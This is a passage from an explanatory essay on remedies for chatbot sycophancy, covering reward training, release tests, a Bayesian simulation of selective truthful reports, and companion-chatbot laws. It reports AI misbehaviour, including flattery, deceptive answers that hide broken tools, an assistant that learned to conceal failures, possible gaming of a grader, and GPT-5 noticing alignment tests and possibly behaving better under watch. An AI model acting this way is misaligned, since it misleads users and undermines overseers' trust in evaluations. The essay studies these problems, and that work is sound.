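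OpenAI still uses signals from users to train GPT-5's *router*, the component that decides which of several models should answer a message. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. User approval can therefore influence which model someone talks to, even if that model was never trained on it.

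### Rewarding correction and honest failure

Developers can penalise sycophancy directly in the reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

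These are the best published figures for a remedy in a widely used product, but they compare two whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of the new reward. OpenAI did not say in the system card whether it tested with the same grader it used in training. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader misses. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models gives some reason for caution, since it found no significant fall in sycophancy across the industry since 2024. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that training against visible sycophancy will eventually produce a kind people do not notice, though it accepts that making the most blatant flattery subtler is a large improvement for now.

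Rewarding correctness works best when the developer knows the right answer in advance. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. The table shows how often the model and its predecessor, o3, gave deceptive answers in similar tests.

| Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken web-browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
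| A question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| A coding task with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |

Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to hide this sort of failure because its users could not see that the tool had broken. A developer who breaks the tool on purpose knows that it is broken and can check whether the assistant reports it. But this method only works for cases that a developer can construct and check, which excludes much personal advice.

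Honest answers can also look worse on a leaderboard. On a test of short factual questions without web access, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, a small version of GPT-5's reasoning model, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model higher.

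### Over-correction

A model that learns not to give way to users may also learn to ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, designed a test that measures the two separately. A model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the researchers suggest a wrong one and ask whether the model is sure. If it is wrong, they supply a reference note with evidence for the right answer. This gives two rates:

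unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure / answers that were right at first

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers that were wrong at first

A good model rarely abandons a correct answer when a user wrongly objects, and usually fixes a wrong answer when a user correctly objects. A model that always follows the latest message does both 100% of the time. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measures only how often models give up correct answers.

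Ma and colleagues tested four small open models. Before any extra training, their average rates of unsupported yielding ranged from 17% to 74%, and their rates of rational updating from 54% to 64%. When the researchers attributed the same evidence to the user, as the user's opinion, rational updating fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. The models therefore gave less weight to evidence when it came from the user, although most often gave way to a user who offered no evidence.

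The researchers then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. One version learned only to resist pressure, and another also learned to accept evidence. Each cell in the table gives the percentage-point change for Llama-3.1 8B in yielding, then in updating on a reference note, then in updating on the same note presented as the user's opinion.

| Questions | Trained only to resist pressure | Trained on both |
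|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

The drawback was greatest in checking claims. The training kept the model from abandoning about 33 of every 100 right answers that users challenged without a reason, but it also kept the model from correcting about 54 of every 100 wrong answers when someone supplied good evidence. Counting only these two effects, the training would make the final answers more accurate only if baseless challenges to right answers were more than about 1.6 times as common as good evidence against wrong ones. The ratio would have to be higher in practice, because the training also made the model's first answers less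 accurate, by 7.1 points.

Training on both skills was usually better, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question type. Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, gave way more often after being trained to resist it.

The researchers found that mostly the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other. They also separated the two patterns as far as they could and then adjusted the models' internal activity directly, with modest gains that varied between models.

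Larger models may separate the two better. The test's reference notes always support the right answer, so a model that accepts every note gets a perfect score for updating. Adding misleading notes from weak sources would show whether a model weighs evidence or just accepts it.

### Ratings after the consequences

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one optional mode trained and judged on later outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards a goal. They give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about an uncertain romance. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of single replies would never penalise the repetition.

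They describe three ways to build such a reward, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part, and use the prediction as a reward.
3. Follow users up over time and compare whole conversations by their results.

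The first still relies on a proxy, and a model could learn to produce the right-sounding phrases. The last comes closest to what the developer wants, but few people answer follow-up questions, and those who do may not be typical. Asking about someone's divorce a month later also raises privacy concerns. Anderson and colleagues accept these difficulties and want data collection to be minimal and voluntary. They did not test the idea, so it is unclear whether such a reward would be accurate enough to train on.

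### Tests that can stop a launch

A release test is run after training to keep a sycophantic model from reaching the public. OpenAI had no such test for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it released because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. A week later, OpenAI promised several changes, some of which can now be checked.

| Promise in May 2025 | Published evidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
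| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Sycophancy results for GPT-5 | Yes, for that launch |
| Make A/B tests more informative | Sycophancy measured among GPT-5's real users | Yes, for that launch |
| Let problems with behaviour block a launch, even if A/B results are good | Tests that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra | Not shown for sycophancy |
| Give more weight to testers' judgement | None that outsiders can check | Unknown |
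| Sometimes let volunteers try a model early | The promise covers only "some cases" | Too vague to check |
| Explain smaller updates and their known limitations | Test results for an October 2025 update | At least partly, once |

The first two promises matter most. The GPT-5 results that support them came out about a week after Georgetown Law's review. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers the October update, reports a new test of emotional reliance on the chatbot and says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. But all these figures come from OpenAI.

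The promise to block launches is harder to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. The company introduced them alongside other safeguards because the model can carry out cyberattacks. The tests show that OpenAI can hold back a model because of its behaviour, but not that it would do so because of a high sycophancy score.

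A company also has to decide how much a few testers' doubts should count against good A/B results from many users. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being more sycophantic than its predecessor, and that a good A/B result is equally likely whether it is or not. A good result then leaves the chance at 20%, however many users took part. Suppose also that testers say something feels wrong about 60% of the models that are more sycophantic and 10% of the others. If they object, the chance that the model is more sycophantic rises to 60%. The number of testers matters less than whether they can tell when a model is more sycophantic. Acting on their objections would delay some releases unnecessarily, since 40% of the models they object to would be fine.

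The threshold matters too. A rule that a new model must be no more sycophantic than the last one would have blocked the April update but allowed the version OpenAI restored, which critics already considered sycophantic.

Outside auditors can check a company's figures, but their tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception, the model showed awareness that it was in an alignment test in 14% of samples. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* concludes that the model may have behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. An auditor who graded a random sample of real conversations would avoid this problem, but would need access to users' private messages.

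### True statements and warnings

Another remedy is to stop chatbots from stating falsehoods. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens when a chatbot can say only true things but chooses which ones to mention. Their user is an ideal reasoner who starts out undecided between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

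1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim.
3. It reports one of them. With probability π it gives whatever report best supports the user's statement, and otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability.

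In the basic version, the chatbot can invent sycophantic reports, while a second version allows only true ones. The researchers also compared a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial with one who knows it may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. For each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they ran 10,000 conversations and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

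| User | Chatbot | How often the user became sure of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Can invent evidence | Significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1; 50% at π = 1 |
| Unaware | True statements only | Less often than above, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 |
| Warned | Can invent evidence | At most about 1.5%; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 to 0.5 |
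| Warned | True statements only | At most about 1.5%; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 |

A short calculation shows how true statements can mislead. Each report in favour of a claim multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so 12 more reports for the false claim than against it are enough to make an unaware user 99% sure of it. A true report picked at random supports the false claim 40% of the time. But when the user states the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever either piece of evidence does, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Once she is nearly certain of the false claim, the chance that the next report supports it is therefore

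0.4 + 0.24π

If π is above about 0.42, this chance exceeds one half, and talking to the chatbot tends to strengthen her mistake. If the chatbot can invent evidence, the chance is 0.4 + 0.6π, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. Even below these thresholds, an unlucky run of reports can convince her.

The warning helped a great deal, because the user could notice the chatbot kept agreeing with her and discount its reports. Extreme sycophancy was easiest to notice, so when the chatbot could invent evidence, the warned user's risk fell once π reached 0.6. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because sycophancy is harder to notice when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

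Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversations arbitrarily, so their percentages are not forecasts. They cite SycEval for a realistic π of 50–70%, but that test also counts cases where the user was right. Their simulated user has no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult, and most real conversations are much shorter than 100 rounds. They describe an ideal reasoner as the most robust user we can expect, but a person who ignored the chatbot would be safer. The simulation does establish that neither accuracy nor awareness is enough to rule out the problem.

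Chandra and colleagues also note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions while using chatbots, came to suspect that their chatbots were being sycophantic but kept spiralling. They cite other research in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even welcome.

In the simulation, a chatbot that had to report both pieces of evidence could not mislead by leaving one out. A real question may have hundreds of relevant facts, so a rule against misleading omissions would require someone to decide which ones matter.

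### What the law covers

Laws can change what a company gains from flattery, but few mention flattery. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Ten have extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional dependency and manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. A chatbot could follow these rules and still agree with a teenager's mistakes.

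New York has since gone further with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists "flattery or sycophancy" among the features that companies may not offer to minors. Companies must check a user's age before offering these features, so the ban also protects adults who have not proved their age. The law covers general assistants as well as companion chatbots, with exceptions for tools limited to a purpose such as customer service. It also restricts a chatbot's use of personal information from earlier sessions, which could reduce the sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles.

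Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), says the broad wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company's safest response might be a model that withholds deserved praise, or one that sticks to its answer when a child correctly disputes it. The Business Council, an employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would also have covered educational and research tools that benefit minors.

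California's approach could affect more adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a law signed in September 2026 requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Levy reports that California also now requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit. That could bring outside scrutiny of sycophancy if auditors treat it as one of those risks.

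Consumer protection law covers adults, but it mostly concerns what companies claim about their products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Its ban on deception applies to a company that advertises an impartial chatbot and sells a flattering one, although a flattering reply to a user's poem is not itself false advertising. The ban also applies to a shop whose chatbot invents a product's material, as the models trained on simulated sales did.

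The ban on unfair practices could apply to the design itself, but only if the design causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Encouraging someone to stop taking medication might meet that standard, but ordinary flattery would not. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they profit from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. Such orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

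Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and California's attorney general has since sued it over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Suing over a company's claims works less well if the company makes no promises about candour, because it then has fewer claims to defend. But the sums can still be large enough to change a company's behaviour. The October suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

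The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability with similar effect. Severe cases of sycophancy might fall under these bans, but it is uncertain whether behaviour learned from user ratings counts as "purposefully manipulative". Everyday agreement with a user's mistakes would rarely cause enough harm to be covered.

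### Choosing an agreeable assistant

New York's law lets adults keep a flattering chatbot once they prove their age. This accommodates a serious objection to stricter rules, that adults are entitled to choose an agreeable assistant. People already choose sympathetic friends and newspapers that share their politics, and some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' research said affirmation helped them. A company that decides what is good for its users may also impose values they do not share.

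Anderson and colleagues want their proposed mode to be optional because of this objection. Users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think with them or challenge them. When it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because the default setting and the names of the options still influence what people choose.

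The objection is strongest for tone, because users who ask for encouragement can see what they are getting and have made an informed choice. It is weaker for false agreement, because users who ask for a friendly assistant do not know which of its answers will be wrong. Rathje and colleagues' results also suggest that a company could give people the warmth they chose without leaving out the facts they need.

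Sycophancy can also harm people other than the user. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an agreeable adviser made people less willing to repair a relationship, and the other person in the conflict had not chosen that adviser.

Users need to know more than the name of a personality to make an informed choice. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. A company could also publish how often its "friendly" and "candid" settings agree with a user who is wrong. An adult who saw both figures and still chose the friendly setting would have a much stronger claim to have that choice respected.
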